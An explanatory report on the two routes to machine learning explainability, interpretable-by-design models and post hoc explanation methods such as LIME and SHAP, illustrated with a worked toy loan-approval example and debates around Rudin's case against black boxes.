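# Two Routes to Explainability: Simpler Models, Better Explanation Methods, and Their Combination

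## What are the two routes to explainability?

Explainability is a field of machine learning that studies how people can understand what an AI model does and why it produces a particular output. Researchers pursue it in two ways. Some build models that are simple or orderly enough for a person to read. Others develop methods to explain a model, usually a complex one, after it has been trained. A growing body of work combines the two, for example by training a network so that explanation methods work better on it.

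Interest in explainability comes largely from where people now use such models. Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, list credit scoring, medical diagnosis, hiring and autonomous driving. They add that many laws and institutions assume a person can ask why a decision went against them, which fails if the decision came from a system whose outputs can't be explained.

### Why visible numbers can still be opaque

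A model is a function that turns data into a prediction. Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, write it as f_θ(x), where x is the input and θ stands for the parameters, the numbers learned during training and fixed afterward. Parameters that multiply something are called weights. Rudner and Toner give the example of a model that predicts salary from two variables, age and years of schooling. A linear model multiplies each variable by its own weight and adds the results. A reader can compare the weights to see which variable affects the prediction more, provided the two variables have comparable ranges.

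A neural network chains many such sums together. Each unit, or neuron, multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds them, and then applies a simple step, such as replacing a negative total with zero. The result is the unit's activation. Unlike the weights, activations change from one input to the next. Training adjusts the weights to lower the training loss, which measures how far the model's predictions are from the right answers on the training examples.

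As a toy example, suppose a lender approves a loan only if the applicant's income and credit history are both good. Each is coded as 1 for good or 0 for not good, so there are four possible applicants. If they are equally likely, one in four gets the loan. The developer can see past applications and the lender's decisions, but not the rule. If the loss is the average squared difference between prediction and decision, a model that refuses everybody has a loss of 1/4, and a perfect model has a loss of 0.

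Here is a small network that reaches 0. It has two units between input and output:

- A = 2 × income − credit, or zero if that is negative
- B = income, or zero if that is negative
- output = 2 × B − A

| Income | Credit history | A | B | Output | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | approve |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | refuse |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | refuse |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | refuse |

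The network is hard to read even though every number is on the page. Credit history enters once, with a minus sign, which makes it look as if good credit counts against the applicant. To work out the rule, a reader has to notice that A also has a minus sign in the last line, and then that the zero cut-off matters. A loan officer would have no name for what A measures. Another network does the same job with one unit, income + credit − 1, again with negative totals set to zero. Most people can see after a moment that this unit fires only when both are good. Both networks have zero loss, so training does not favor the readable one.

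A person can work this out with pencil and paper for two units, but not for millions or billions of weights. Rudner and Toner consider "black box" a slightly wrong name for neural networks, because researchers know the arithmetic and can print every parameter. They have trouble connecting the numbers to anything people care about, such as why a model took a cat for a dog. They also can't list the model's behaviour case by case, as the table above does. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025) points out that the number of rows grows exponentially with the number of input variables. A hundred yes/no variables already need about 1.3 × 10^30 rows.

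### How the distinction arose

Lipton (2016) gave the standard statement of the two routes in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*. He complained that researchers kept calling their models interpretable without saying what they meant. He traced the demand for interpretability to a mismatch between what training optimises and what people want from a model in use. The usual scores only compare predictions with correct answers, so they miss some failures. One of his examples is a model Caruana and colleagues built to predict death from pneumonia, which assigned a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. The pattern in the records was real, because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have taken that care away.

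Lipton sorted the proposed approaches to explainability under two questions. Transparency addresses "How does the model work?", and post hoc explanation addresses "what else can the model tell me?" Transparency has three levels. A model is simulatable if a person can take an input and the parameters and work through every calculation in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. The third level, algorithmic transparency, concerns the training procedure. One can prove that training a linear model converges to a unique solution, but nobody can guarantee in advance that training a deep network will work on a new problem.

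A model can meet one of these levels without meeting another, though some later writers tie the levels more closely together. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a survey that adopted them, treats any simulatable model as also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. The two-unit loan network is a small counterexample under Lipton's wording, because anybody can compute it by hand but A has no intuitive meaning.

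Post hoc explanation, as Lipton describes it, includes a text that justifies a decision, a picture of what a network has learned, an account of what mattered for one particular prediction, and a list of similar past cases. None of these has to reveal how the model works. They are attractive because they can be applied to a finished model without making its predictions worse. But Lipton warned that someone who tunes explanations until people like them may end up with plausible ones that mislead. He compared this to college admissions decisions that officials attributed to "leadership" or "originality" when the real reason was race or gender.

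He also argued that a long rule list, a deep decision tree or a linear model with thousands of inputs may be less transparent than a compact neural network. Even a readable weight can be fragile. For example, the association between vaccination and flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency. He called the division between transparency and post hoc explanation useful but "not absolute", because some post hoc techniques are meant to show what individual parameters do.

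The division persisted anyway. Biran and Cotton drew an equivalent one in 2017 under different names, as *On the Semantic Interpretability of Artificial Intelligence Models* (2019) notes, and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still sorts its candidate models by Lipton's three levels while conceding that interpretability remains ill-defined. In practice, someone deploying a system can either choose a model that people can follow as it stands, or accept one that they cannot follow and map it onto a simpler one that they can, called a surrogate model. A surrogate short enough to understand must leave something out, because a complete one would be as hard to read as the original.

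### What each route may cost

*Interpretable machine learning* (Murdoch, Singh and colleagues, 2019) sets out three standards for judging an interpretation, which can be used to identify what each route loses. Predictive accuracy is how well the model captures the relationships in the data. Descriptive accuracy is how well the interpretation captures what the model has learned. Relevancy is whether the interpretation gives a particular audience insight into its problem.

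Errors can therefore arise between the world and the model, or between the model and its explanation. Building a readable model keeps descriptive accuracy high because the explanation differs little, if at all, from the model itself, but restricting the model to simple forms may reduce predictive accuracy. Explaining a finished model does not change its predictive accuracy, but the explanation may have low descriptive accuracy.

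In the loan case, a developer who wants a readable model fits a short rule to the past decisions, ideally "approve if income and credit history are both good, otherwise refuse". This rule is the model itself, so removing the credit history condition would change who gets a loan. The risk is that the rule is too simple. For example, "approve if income is good" is wrong about one applicant in four. A developer who prefers post hoc explanation trains a network, perhaps the two-unit one above, and leaves it unchanged. The developer then studies it from the outside, asking how the output would change if a given applicant's credit history went from good to bad, or how much each input variable contributed, if a joint condition can be split into separate scores at all. The risk here is an oversimplified explanation, such as "the network goes by income", which misdescribes a network that makes no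 mistakes.

How much predictive accuracy people lose by choosing an interpretable model varies a good deal. *Interpretability in ML*, a forum overview of the field, reports an informal trial with handwritten digits. A small decision tree trained on five properties a person would understand, such as the digit's width and number of corners, got 33% of the training images right. A tree of the same depth that used raw pixel values got 50%, though nobody could say why it picked those pixels. By contrast, Murdoch and colleagues describe a stroke predictor that consists of seven if-then statements. Its developers built it from the records of 12,586 patients with atrial fibrillation, and its accuracy was competitive with that of other methods. In another of their examples, researchers worked with climate scientists to find three quantities that were enough for a simple classifier to tell arctic cloud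 from ice. The trade-off is common, but it depends heavily on whether somebody can find good input variables.

Murdoch and colleagues would try a readable model first. If it predicts well enough and tells its audience something useful, they prefer it to a complex model with an explanation attached. They keep post hoc methods for problems like image analysis, where simple models fall short, and briefly note that combining the two is sometimes ideal.

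On either route, an explanation's relevancy depends on its audience. A refused applicant wants to know what to change, while an auditor wants the whole rule. Murdoch and colleagues observe that in genomics, a patient, a doctor, a biologist and a statistician may each want a different interpretation of the same model. Barbiero and colleagues include the audience in their definition of interpretability. They call a function interpretable to a given user if the user's own reasoning, after a suitable translation of terms, reaches the same results from the same inputs. Interpretability therefore comes in degrees, because the results may match for some inputs and not others.

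### Faithfulness, and the trouble with measuring it

Descriptive accuracy is hard to measure. Murdoch and colleagues say that researchers often show only a few hand-picked explanations that look reasonable, which proves very little. They suggest testing explanation methods on invented problems with a known answer. The researcher writes down a rule, generates data from it, trains a model until it predicts almost perfectly, and checks whether the explanation recovers the rule. The loan example is a small test of this kind.

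It also exposes a limit of such tests. "Approves if both are good" perfectly describes the outputs of both loan networks, but it doesn't describe unit A. An explanation can recover the rule behind the data and still miss how this particular network arrives at its answer. *Achieving descriptive accuracy in explanations via argumentation*, a paper on explaining probabilistic classifiers, makes a similar distinction between descriptive accuracy, which concerns a model's inner workings, and "fidelity", which other authors define as how well an explanatory model imitates the outputs. Some papers also call that imitation "faithfulness". Here, faithfulness has the stricter and more useful sense of how closely an explanation matches the computation that produced the output, as opposed to how plausible it sounds. Matching outputs may be enough for a refused applicant, but it may not be for an engineer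 who wants to know how the network will behave on inputs nobody has tried.

### A test for telling the routes apart

Lipton's two questions sort methods by what people hope to learn from them. In *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) propose a sharper test: a model is interpretable by design if the parts a person can read lie on the path that computes the output, so that changing them directly changes the output. The one-line loan rule passes. A surrogate fitted to the loan network fails, because even completely rewriting the surrogate would not change the network's decisions.

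The test's weak spot is the word "readable". Unit A is also on the computation path, and switching it off would change the decisions, so that an applicant with good income and bad credit would get the loan. Some post hoc methods for language models work this way, by intervening on internal parts and watching the output, and Gao and colleagues accept that this makes them more faithful than methods that only imitate or correlate. But nobody gave A a meaning when building the network. An experiment can settle whether a part is on the path, but whether it is readable still depends on the reader, and according to the survey, the field has no accepted measure of readability.

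Hybrid designs cause a different difficulty. A concept bottleneck is a layer of named, human-chosen concepts through which a model's prediction must pass. If these concepts leave out something useful, accuracy drops, so some developers add a side channel, a second path that carries unnamed information around the concepts. In the loan case, such a model would compute "income is good" and "credit history is good" and also pass along a third, unnamed number. Changing either named concept may change the decision, so the model passes the test. But the third number can also change the decision, and a person who reads only the two concepts might never learn that it reflects, say, the applicant's postcode. Gao and colleagues count such hybrids as interpretable by design and describe them as giving up some structural fidelity for better performance. That classification is reasonable, but it leaves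 open how much of any given decision depended on the named concepts.

The same survey suggests that the two routes need not compete. Post hoc tools can check whether a supposedly readable model works as its labels suggest, and constraints on a model's structure can make post hoc analysis more faithful. So far, these ideas are more directions for research than findings.

### Words that change meaning between authors

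Papers on this subject use "interpretable" and "explainable" in conflicting ways. Rudner and Toner treat "interpretability" and "explainability" as synonyms. Murdoch and colleagues put both routes under "interpretable". Gao and colleagues call one route intrinsic interpretability and the other post hoc explanation. Gambhir and colleagues use "interpretability" for a model's structure and "explainability" for whether one can connect that structure to existing scientific knowledge. Under their definitions, a model must be at least somewhat interpretable to be explainable, yet many people would call a neural network with a good post hoc explanation explainable but not interpretable.

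This report uses *explainability* as the umbrella word for both routes. A model is *interpretable by design* if its readable parts compute its output, so that changing them changes the output. A *post hoc explanation* is an account of a trained model's behaviour, made without changing the model. Most papers on tabular data use "feature" for an item of input such as age or income. This report calls those items *input variables* and uses *feature* for a pattern in a network's internal activity that stands for something. Murdoch and colleagues mention an early example from a text-processing network, in which researchers found individual dimensions that tracked whether the current position was inside a quotation.

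## How is a model made simple enough to read, and what does it cost?

Models that people can read as they stand mostly deal with tabular data, in which each row is a case, such as a loan applicant, and each column is an input variable. To build one, a developer restricts the form the model may take and then searches for the most accurate model of that form. The search usually minimises a sum:

loss + λ × size

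The developer chooses λ (lambda), the penalty for each unit of model size. Researchers call adding this penalty regularisation. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) treats λ as the reduction in training error needed to justify each unit of added size. If size means the number of rules and λ is 0.01, the search adds a rule only if it reduces training error by at least one percentage point.

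### Scoring systems

A scoring system gives each person points for a few facts and adds them up. Doctors have written hundreds of them by hand. Criminologists have used them since at least 1928, when the Burgess model raised a prisoner's predicted risk of violating parole for traits such as being a "recent immigrant". Mathematically, a scoring system is a linear model with whole-number weights, most of them zero.

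An algorithm that learns one from data minimises

(1/n) × Σ log(1 + exp(−y_i × s_i)) + λ × (number of non-zero weights)

Here n is the number of past cases, s_i is the score of case i, and y_i is +1 if the outcome happened and −1 if it did not. The first part, the logistic loss, is large when a score is far from zero and has the opposite sign to y_i. In Rudin's version each weight must be a whole number from −10 to 10, so ten variables allow 21^10, or about 17 trillion, combinations. Rudin says that fitting ordinary weights and then rounding them tends to give inaccurate models. One of her collaborators spent months trying to build a scoring system by adding, removing and rounding variables by hand.

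The RiskSLIM algorithm replaces the curved loss with flat surfaces that lie below it, which makes the problem easier to solve. If the solution has whole-number weights, the algorithm adds another flat surface at that point to tighten the approximation. If a weight is fractional, such as 3.4, it splits the problem into one branch where the weight is at most 3 and another where it is at least 4. With a moderate number of variables, it finds the best scoring system, or one close to it, in a few minutes, however many cases there are.

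One of the resulting systems estimates the risk that a person will be arrested within three years of release. Its five items include one point for being 18 to 24 at release and minus one for being 40 or over. A total score of s corresponds to a risk of 1/(1 + e^(1−s)). A 20-year-old with no prior arrests scores 1, which gives a risk of 50%, while a 45-year-old with none scores −1, which gives a risk of 11.9%.

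### Sparse trees and rule lists

A decision tree splits cases on one variable at a time until each case reaches a leaf, which holds a prediction. A rule list is a tree with a single trunk: if a condition holds, the list gives a prediction, and otherwise the case moves on to the next condition. The objective for a tree is

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of leaves

The usual tree-building algorithms, such as CART from 1984, pick the split that looks best at each step and prune the tree afterward, rather than searching for the minimum of this sum. Rudin warns that such greedy methods might use 200 conditions where five would give the same accuracy.

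A greedy method can fail even on the loan rule from the previous section, which approves an applicant only if income and credit history are both good. Refusing everybody is wrong for about one applicant in four, and so are the best predictions after a split on income alone. An algorithm that accepts only splits that immediately lower the error rate would therefore reject that split and stop, even though two splits together bring the error to zero. CART avoids this failure because it scores a split by how uniform the resulting groups are, but it can fail in the same way on other data. Under the objective above, the value is 1/4 + λ for refusing everybody and 3λ for the exact tree, which has three leaves, so the exact tree has the lower value whenever λ is below 1/8.

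An optimal method compares whole models, but it can reject most of them without building them. Suppose rule lists are scored on their mistakes and length, with lower scores being better, and the best list so far scores 0.30. If the first few rules of another list already score 0.31, adding more rules cannot lower that score, so the algorithm drops every list that begins that way. Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists (CORELS) combines mathematical bounds on the search with fast data structures, and it found the best list for a set of criminal records from Broward County, Florida, in less than a minute.

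### Additive models with pairwise terms

A generalised additive model gives each input variable a curve of its own. The version with pairwise terms is

F(x) = f0 + Σ f_i(x_i) + Σ f_ij(x_i, x_j)

where f0 is a constant, f_i is the curve for one variable and f_ij is a two-way table for a pair. The curves can have any shape. To follow a prediction, a person looks up each variable's contribution and adds them.

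Explainable Boosting Machines (EBMs) learn the curves by boosting, which means correcting the remaining errors a little at a time. The algorithm fits a very small tree to the current errors using one variable, such as age, and adds a fraction of that tree to the age curve. It does the same for every other variable, then repeats the cycle thousands of times. Because each tree uses only one variable, the age trees add up to a single age curve. The algorithm then holds the curves fixed, ranks pairs of variables by how much of the remaining error each pair could remove, and fits terms for the top few. Capping the number of pairs limits the model's complexity, as λ does in a tree.

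*An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing* (Laub, Pho and Wong, 2025) uses a small neural network for each variable and each pair of variables. Training minimises the average loss plus several weighted penalties, which can favour fewer terms or smoother curves. The method can also force a curve to run in one direction so that, for example, a premium never falls as past claims rise. People can't read the weights inside these networks, but they don't need to, because a plot of each network's output shows everything it contributes to the price.

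### The loan rule in each form

The best additive fit to the loan rule without a pairwise term is −1/4 + income/2 + credit/2. The table shows the fit with and without that term.

| Income | Credit history | Right answer | Additive fit | Pairwise term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3/4 | +1/4 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | −1/4 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 | −1/4 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −1/4 | +1/4 | 0 |

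The additive fit is off by 1/4 for every applicant, so its average squared error is 1/16. The variance of the right answers is 3/16, so the fit explains two thirds of it. The pairwise term explains the remaining third but makes the model harder to read. Good credit adds 1/2 through its own curve, and the pairwise term adds another 1/2 if income is good or subtracts 1/2 if it is not.

A tree with two splits is exact, and so is a scoring system that gives one point for each good variable and approves at two points. Even the additive fit makes the right decision for all four applicants if the lender approves scores above 1/2. The third that the additive fit loses matters only to someone who uses the score as a number, for example to set an interest rate.

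The best form of model depends on the rule it has to represent. If a lender approves anybody who meets at least five of nine conditions, a scoring system needs only one point per condition and a cut-off, but the smallest exact tree has 252 leaves. If the lender flags applications in which two identity checks disagree, a tree needs only three splits, but the best additive model without a pairwise term predicts 1/2 for every application and captures none of the variance. A developer who tries only one form may therefore blame readability in general for problems caused by a poor match between the form and the rule.

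### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Rudin's paper is the best-known argument for models that are interpretable by design. She calls a model a "black box" if it is too complicated for people to follow or if its owner keeps it secret. For high-stakes decisions, such as bail or medical treatment, she wants people to build readable models instead of adding explanations to black boxes.

Rudin argues that an explanation that matched the black box perfectly would make the black box unnecessary, because people could use the explanation instead. An explanation that matches it 90% of the time is wrong in the other 10% of cases, and the user does not know which cases those are. Even an explanation that matches the predictions can misstate the reasons for them. For example, the news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model that included race to the scores of COMPAS, a commercial tool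 that US courts use to predict re-arrest, and alleged that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that age and criminal history are correlated with race, so the linear model could have depended on race even if COMPAS did not.

Rudin also points to practical problems with COMPAS, which needs more than 130 factors. If 1% of the survey entries are wrong, about 73% of the forms will contain at least one mistake. COMPAS also ignores how serious the current crime is. Judges are supposed to account for that themselves, but Rudin suspects that many don't know this. With a short scoring system, they could see what was missing.

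Rudin calls it a myth that people must always trade accuracy for interpretability. A widely reproduced diagram from DARPA, the US military's research agency, shows this trade-off but is not based on data. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Her team gained far more by reading its models, which revealed errors in the data and false assumptions about how they were generated, and then reprocessing the data. Benchmarks that keep the dataset fixed do not measure this gain.

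She therefore suggests that, for certain high-stakes decisions, the law could forbid a black box if an interpretable model performs as well. A milder rule would require vendors to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

The pneumonia model of Caruana and colleagues, in which asthma appeared to lower the risk of death, shows why it helps to be able to read a model. It was an additive model with pairwise terms, so the asthma effect was a separate term that a doctor could recognise as dangerous and a developer could remove. A neural network trained on the same records could have learned the same pattern unnoticed. Removing the term is not a complete fix, because related variables can take over part of the effect if the developer then retrains the model. The case shows that readability helps people find faults, but it doesn't show whether readable models predict as well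 as others.

On that question Rudin's main example is the rule list that CORELS learned from the Broward County records:

- If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
- Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

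Its true and false positive rates on the county's data were similar to those of COMPAS. This is a strong argument against paying for a secret tool with 130 factors, but a weaker one against complex machine learning, because experts designed COMPAS without it. Rudin thinks people could read COMPAS if the company published it. The more relevant evidence is her report that standard machine learning and interpretable methods predict recidivism about equally well, across many definitions of recidivism and types of crime. Even that result may partly reflect how little a criminal record reveals about the future. When chance decides much of the outcome, it limits the accuracy of simple and complex models alike.

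### Why simple and accurate models might be common

Rudin also offers a technical reason to expect good simple models in many fields. It depends on the Rashomon set, which contains all the models of a given kind that predict almost as well as the best one. The statistician Leo Breiman borrowed the name from Kurosawa's film, in which four characters describe the same crimes in entirely different ways. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the set for a class of models F, a training loss L and a tolerance θ:

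{f in F : L(f) ≤ L(best model in F) + θ}

The Rashomon ratio is the share of F that belongs to this set.

With two yes/no variables there are 16 possible loan rules, since each of the four kinds of applicant can get either decision. Only one rule makes no mistakes. If we tolerate errors on one applicant in four, five rules qualify, so the ratio is 5/16. Three of the five are simpler than the correct rule: refuse everybody, approve if income is good, and approve if credit history is good. With any smaller tolerance, only the correct rule qualifies.

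If a large share of a complex class predicts well, and simple models are scattered throughout that class, at least one simple model should predict well too. Semenova and colleagues first prove this for an artificial case in which the simple class is a random sample of the complex one. If a fraction r of the complex class is in the Rashomon set, k random models all miss the set with a probability of roughly (1 − r)^k. The resulting guarantee is that the training loss of the best simple model exceeds the true loss of the best complex model by at most the tolerance plus a sampling error, which shrinks as the data grow. In one example, 1% of 100,000 complex models are good, and a simple class of 526 models is enough for the guarantee to hold with 99% probability.

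Real scoring systems and trees are not random samples. For a more realistic case, the paper assumes that similar models have similar losses and that every good complex model has a simple model close to it. Under these assumptions, a larger Rashomon set contains more simple models. But the second assumption already contains much of the conclusion, and the paper acknowledges that analysts cannot easily verify most such conditions for the methods and data they use. *Revisiting the Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Crook, Schlüter and Speith, 2023) argues that Rudin has given no independent reason to think that Rashomon sets are usually large, or that large ones contain simple models.

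Semenova and colleagues have some experimental support. They trained five kinds of model (logistic regression, single trees, random forests, boosted trees and support vector machines) on each of 38 public classification datasets. To estimate the Rashomon ratio, they sampled 250,000 trees of depth seven for each training split and looked for those whose error was within five percentage points of the lowest that any of the five methods achieved. Where the ratio was large, the five methods performed within about five percentage points of one another, and did nearly as well on new data as on the training data.

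A "large" ratio here is about 10^−37 percent, compared with 10^−40 percent or less for a small one. At such values the random-sample theorem would require a simple class of more than 10^39 models, so the support for the argument comes from the correlation in the experiments, and the theorem's conditions remain unchecked. Five points is also a generous tolerance for decisions about bail or cancer. Still, the experiments suggest an easy first step, which is to run several standard methods and search for a simple model if they all perform alike. Similar performance is only a hint, since the methods also performed alike on some datasets with small ratios.

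Noise in the data may explain why simple models often perform well. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) reports that simpler model classes have a higher Rashomon ratio, which is the share of models in a class that perform well. On 19 datasets, this ratio clearly fell as trees became deeper and linear models more complex. According to the paper, analysts who suspect any noise in their data should expect simpler models to perform well, even if they don't know how much noise there is.

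When the Rashomon set is large, a small change in the data can lead the same algorithm to a completely different tree that is just as accurate. Rudin regards this as an advantage because an expert can pick the tree that makes the most sense, though she notes that not everyone in the field agrees and cites Murdoch and colleagues. A reader can see exactly how one of these trees makes its predictions, but can't conclude from it that the variables it uses matter more in the world than the ones it leaves out.

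### How much accuracy readable models lose on tables

The broadest comparison, reported in INSEAD Knowledge's *Must AI Accuracy Come at the Cost of Comprehensibility?*, covers nearly 100 benchmark classification datasets. For almost 70% of them, people could use a small set of rules, a small tree or a simple linear model without losing accuracy. On the other 30% or so, these simpler models were less accurate.

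Results from single fields tend to be similar. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO asked teams in a competition to build a black box that predicted loan defaults and then explain it. Rudin reports that black boxes and interpretable models performed equally well on these data. Her own team entered an additive model instead of a black box and won a prize. Laub and colleagues tested their additive networks on synthetic and real insurance data and report that the networks beat both traditional actuarial models and other machine learning methods in most cases.

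All of these results come from people who build or recommend readable models, which is a reason for some caution. Rudin makes a similar complaint about work that favors complex models. She says reviewers often reject papers that find little difference between algorithms, which encourages authors to leave out strong simple baselines or tune them badly.

Readable models also face stronger competition now from tabular foundation models, which are large networks trained in advance to work on tables in general. Such a network takes the labelled rows of a new dataset as context and predicts further rows without additional training. Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning*, try to keep most of this accuracy in a linear rule. They first fit one linear model to the predictions of a foundation model called TabICLv2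 across the whole dataset. For each new case, they find the training rows that TabICLv2 represents most similarly to it and fit a second linear model to the first model's errors on those rows. The two linear models together make the prediction. Across 386 evaluations on classification benchmarks, this method was 1.1 percentage points behind TabICLv2, and it beat CatBoost, a popular boosted-tree method, in 266 of them.

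That is a small loss, but the method is less readable than a scoring system. The weights produce the prediction, so the method is interpretable by design in this report's sense, but every case gets its own weights. Eisenberg and colleagues acknowledge that the weights do not show how the input variables affected the choice of similar rows or the fitting of the weights. A refused applicant could learn how much a poor credit history lowered the score, but an auditor looking for the bank's lending rule would find a different rule for each applicant. The 1.1 points therefore do not measure the loss from replacing TabICLv2 with a model that fits on one page.

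### Images, text and unreadable variables

All of this evidence comes from tables whose columns already mean something to people, unlike the individual pixels of an image. Crook and colleagues argue that recognising images and producing language depend on complex patterns spread over many inputs, which people use effortlessly but cannot write down. Researchers spent decades designing input variables for such tasks by hand and got poor results. Deep networks did much better once they had enough computing power to learn their own variables.

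Rudin replies that if a pattern is important enough to help a black box, an interpretable model might find it too. She adds that some patterns that black boxes find are worthless. In one study, a network that read chest X-rays had picked up on the word "portable" in the image, which identified the type of X-ray machine and had nothing to do with the patient's lungs. This is a good reason to inspect networks, but it does not show that a tree or a scoring system could read an X-ray. The history that Crook and colleagues describe suggests that neither could.

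Rudin's better reply is to ask for a different kind of readability. Experts explaining how they identified a bird point to its head or throat and say what it resembles. Chen, Li and colleagues built networks that end in a layer of prototypes, which are parts of training images. Given a new photograph, such a network might match the bird's head to that of a clay-colored sparrow in a training image. It then adds up the weighted similarities to choose a species. She reports that these networks are about as accurate as the ones they were derived from.

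In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote (2023) calls such designs moderate interpretability by design. The strong version uses regression models or trees, which he considers unlikely to match a deep network that does very well on a clinical task. One of his moderate examples is BagNets, which score small patches of an image and combine the scores linearly. On ImageNet, a standard image benchmark, they performed nearly as well as the best deep networks of the time. Another is a mammography model by Barnett and colleagues, which compares a lesion with learned prototypes and uses radiologists' markings to discourage it from relying on irrelevant parts of the image.

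Only part of such a model is readable. People can see that the network matched one throat to another, but not how its layers computed the similarity. In concept bottlenecks, the layers before the named concepts are also opaque. Grote still prefers these models for medicine. He notes that high scores on one medical imaging benchmark often do not carry over to another, and he expects constrained models to be more stable from hospital to hospital. He says this is an empirical claim that a better architecture could refute.

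Tabular data can also have unreadable variables. Crook and colleagues observe that decision trees seem easy to understand largely because people designed the variables in them. They also observe, as Lipton does, that a tree can become unreadable as it grows. Rudin accepts the point about variables, since she limits her claim about accuracy to data with meaningful variables and treats creating them as part of the analyst's job.

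She has a partial solution for large models. A bank could refuse a loan if any one of several hundred conditions holds, such as "at least one recent delinquency and a high percentage of delinquent trades". An applicant who meets this condition needs to see only that condition, because it is a complete reason for the refusal, but an auditor would still have to read all several hundred.

### The work of finding a simple model

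*Do Simpler Models Exist and How Can We Find Them?*, a talk abstract, points out that it is usually easier to train an accurate neural network than to find an accurate tree with few leaves. A network's loss changes smoothly with its weights, so training can follow the slope downhill, but a tree has no such slope because a split is either there or not. Interpretability constraints can make a search exponentially harder. Crook and colleagues add that finding an optimal decision tree is NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm is fast in every case. A proof that a good simple model exists is therefore of little use to someone who cannot find the model.

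Rudin does not dispute that the problem is computationally hard, but she argues that the worst case is not typical and that CORELS and RiskSLIM solve real problems in minutes. One open challenge she lists is solving scoring problems ten times larger than current methods can handle.

Making a model readable also takes human work, because somebody has to decide what "readable" means in the field, construct the variables and clean the data. Rudin thinks that when the stakes are high, a flawed model is worse than this extra work, although she concedes that many organisations have no analysts with the right training. Crook and colleagues agree that high stakes justify the effort, but they think her comparison of the two routes is uneven. She allows skilled people a long time to refine the interpretable model, but does not ask what they could learn about a black box in the same time by analysing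 it with methods designed for its internal structure.

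## How do explanation methods for finished models work, and when do they mislead?

The most widely used post hoc methods produce attributions, scores for how much each input variable, word or image patch contributed to a prediction. Several of these methods run the model on many inputs and record the outputs. They don't require access to the model's weights, so the same code can explain a random forest or a neural network.

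### LIME: a simple model of one neighbourhood

A model that is too complicated to describe as a whole may still behave simply near a single case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, built Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations (LIME) on this idea. LIME explains one prediction in five steps:

1. It describes the input as a list of parts that a person would recognise. In a text the parts are words, and in a photograph they are patches of similar pixels.
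2. It makes thousands of altered copies by removing words or graying out patches at random.
3. It runs the model on every copy.
4. It gives each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original.
5. It fits a linear model to the weighted results, using only a few of the parts. The weights of this small surrogate are the explanation.

The surrogate g minimises

Σ exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²) × (f(z) − g(z))²

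where x is the original input, z is an altered copy, f is the model and D is a measure of distance. The user chooses σ, which sets how quickly a copy's weight falls with distance, and the maximum number of parts. With 5,000 copies, LIME needed less than three seconds on a laptop to explain a prediction by a forest of 1,000 trees. It needed about ten minutes for Inception, a large image network of the time.

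The loan rule shows how much the surrogate's coefficients depend on σ. Suppose an applicant has both a good income and a good credit history. The original gets a weight of 1, a copy with one input changed gets w, and the copy with both changed gets w². If we use each of the four possible applicants once, the best linear surrogate gives income and credit history a coefficient of 1/(1 + w) each. If distance makes no difference (w = 1), each coefficient is 1/2, as in the additive fit of the previous section. If w is 1/2, each is 2/3, and as w approaches 0, so that only the nearest copies count, each approaches 1. The model is the same in all three cases, so the user can't determine the right neighbourhood from the model alone.

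Ribeiro and colleagues pointed out two other limits. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", a list of image patches can't explain the label, because the tone covers the whole image. And if the model is highly nonlinear even close to the input, no linear surrogate will fit it well. LIME can measure this second problem by checking how well the surrogate predicts the model's outputs on the altered copies. Ribeiro and colleagues also considered the method fairly robust to the randomness of its samples. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) disagreed, arguing that sampling is one of several sources of uncertainty in a LIME explanation that users should not overlook.

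### Shapley values: dividing up a prediction

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, started instead from a list of properties that a set of attributions ought to have and looked for a method that satisfies them. They used Shapley values, a tool from cooperative game theory that divides a payoff among players who earned it together. In their method, called SHAP, the players are the input variables, and the payoff is the gap between the model's prediction for one case and its average prediction.

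The attribution of input variable i is

φ_i = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ f(S and i) − f(S) ]

M is the number of input variables, and the sum runs over every set S of variables that leaves out i. f(S) is the model's average output when we know only the variables in S. We can get the same result by revealing the applicant's data one variable at a time, noting how much the expected output changes at each step, and averaging each variable's change over all possible orders.

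If the four kinds of applicant are equally likely, the loan rule's expected output is 1/4 before we know anything about the applicant. Suppose the applicant is good on both counts.

| Order | After the first input | After the second | Income's share | Credit history's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income first | 1/2 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Credit history first | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Average | | | 3/8 | 3/8 |

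The baseline of 1/4 and the two shares of 3/8 add up to the output of 1. For an applicant with good income and bad credit, the same procedure gives income +1/8 and credit history −3/8, which add up with the baseline to the output of 0.

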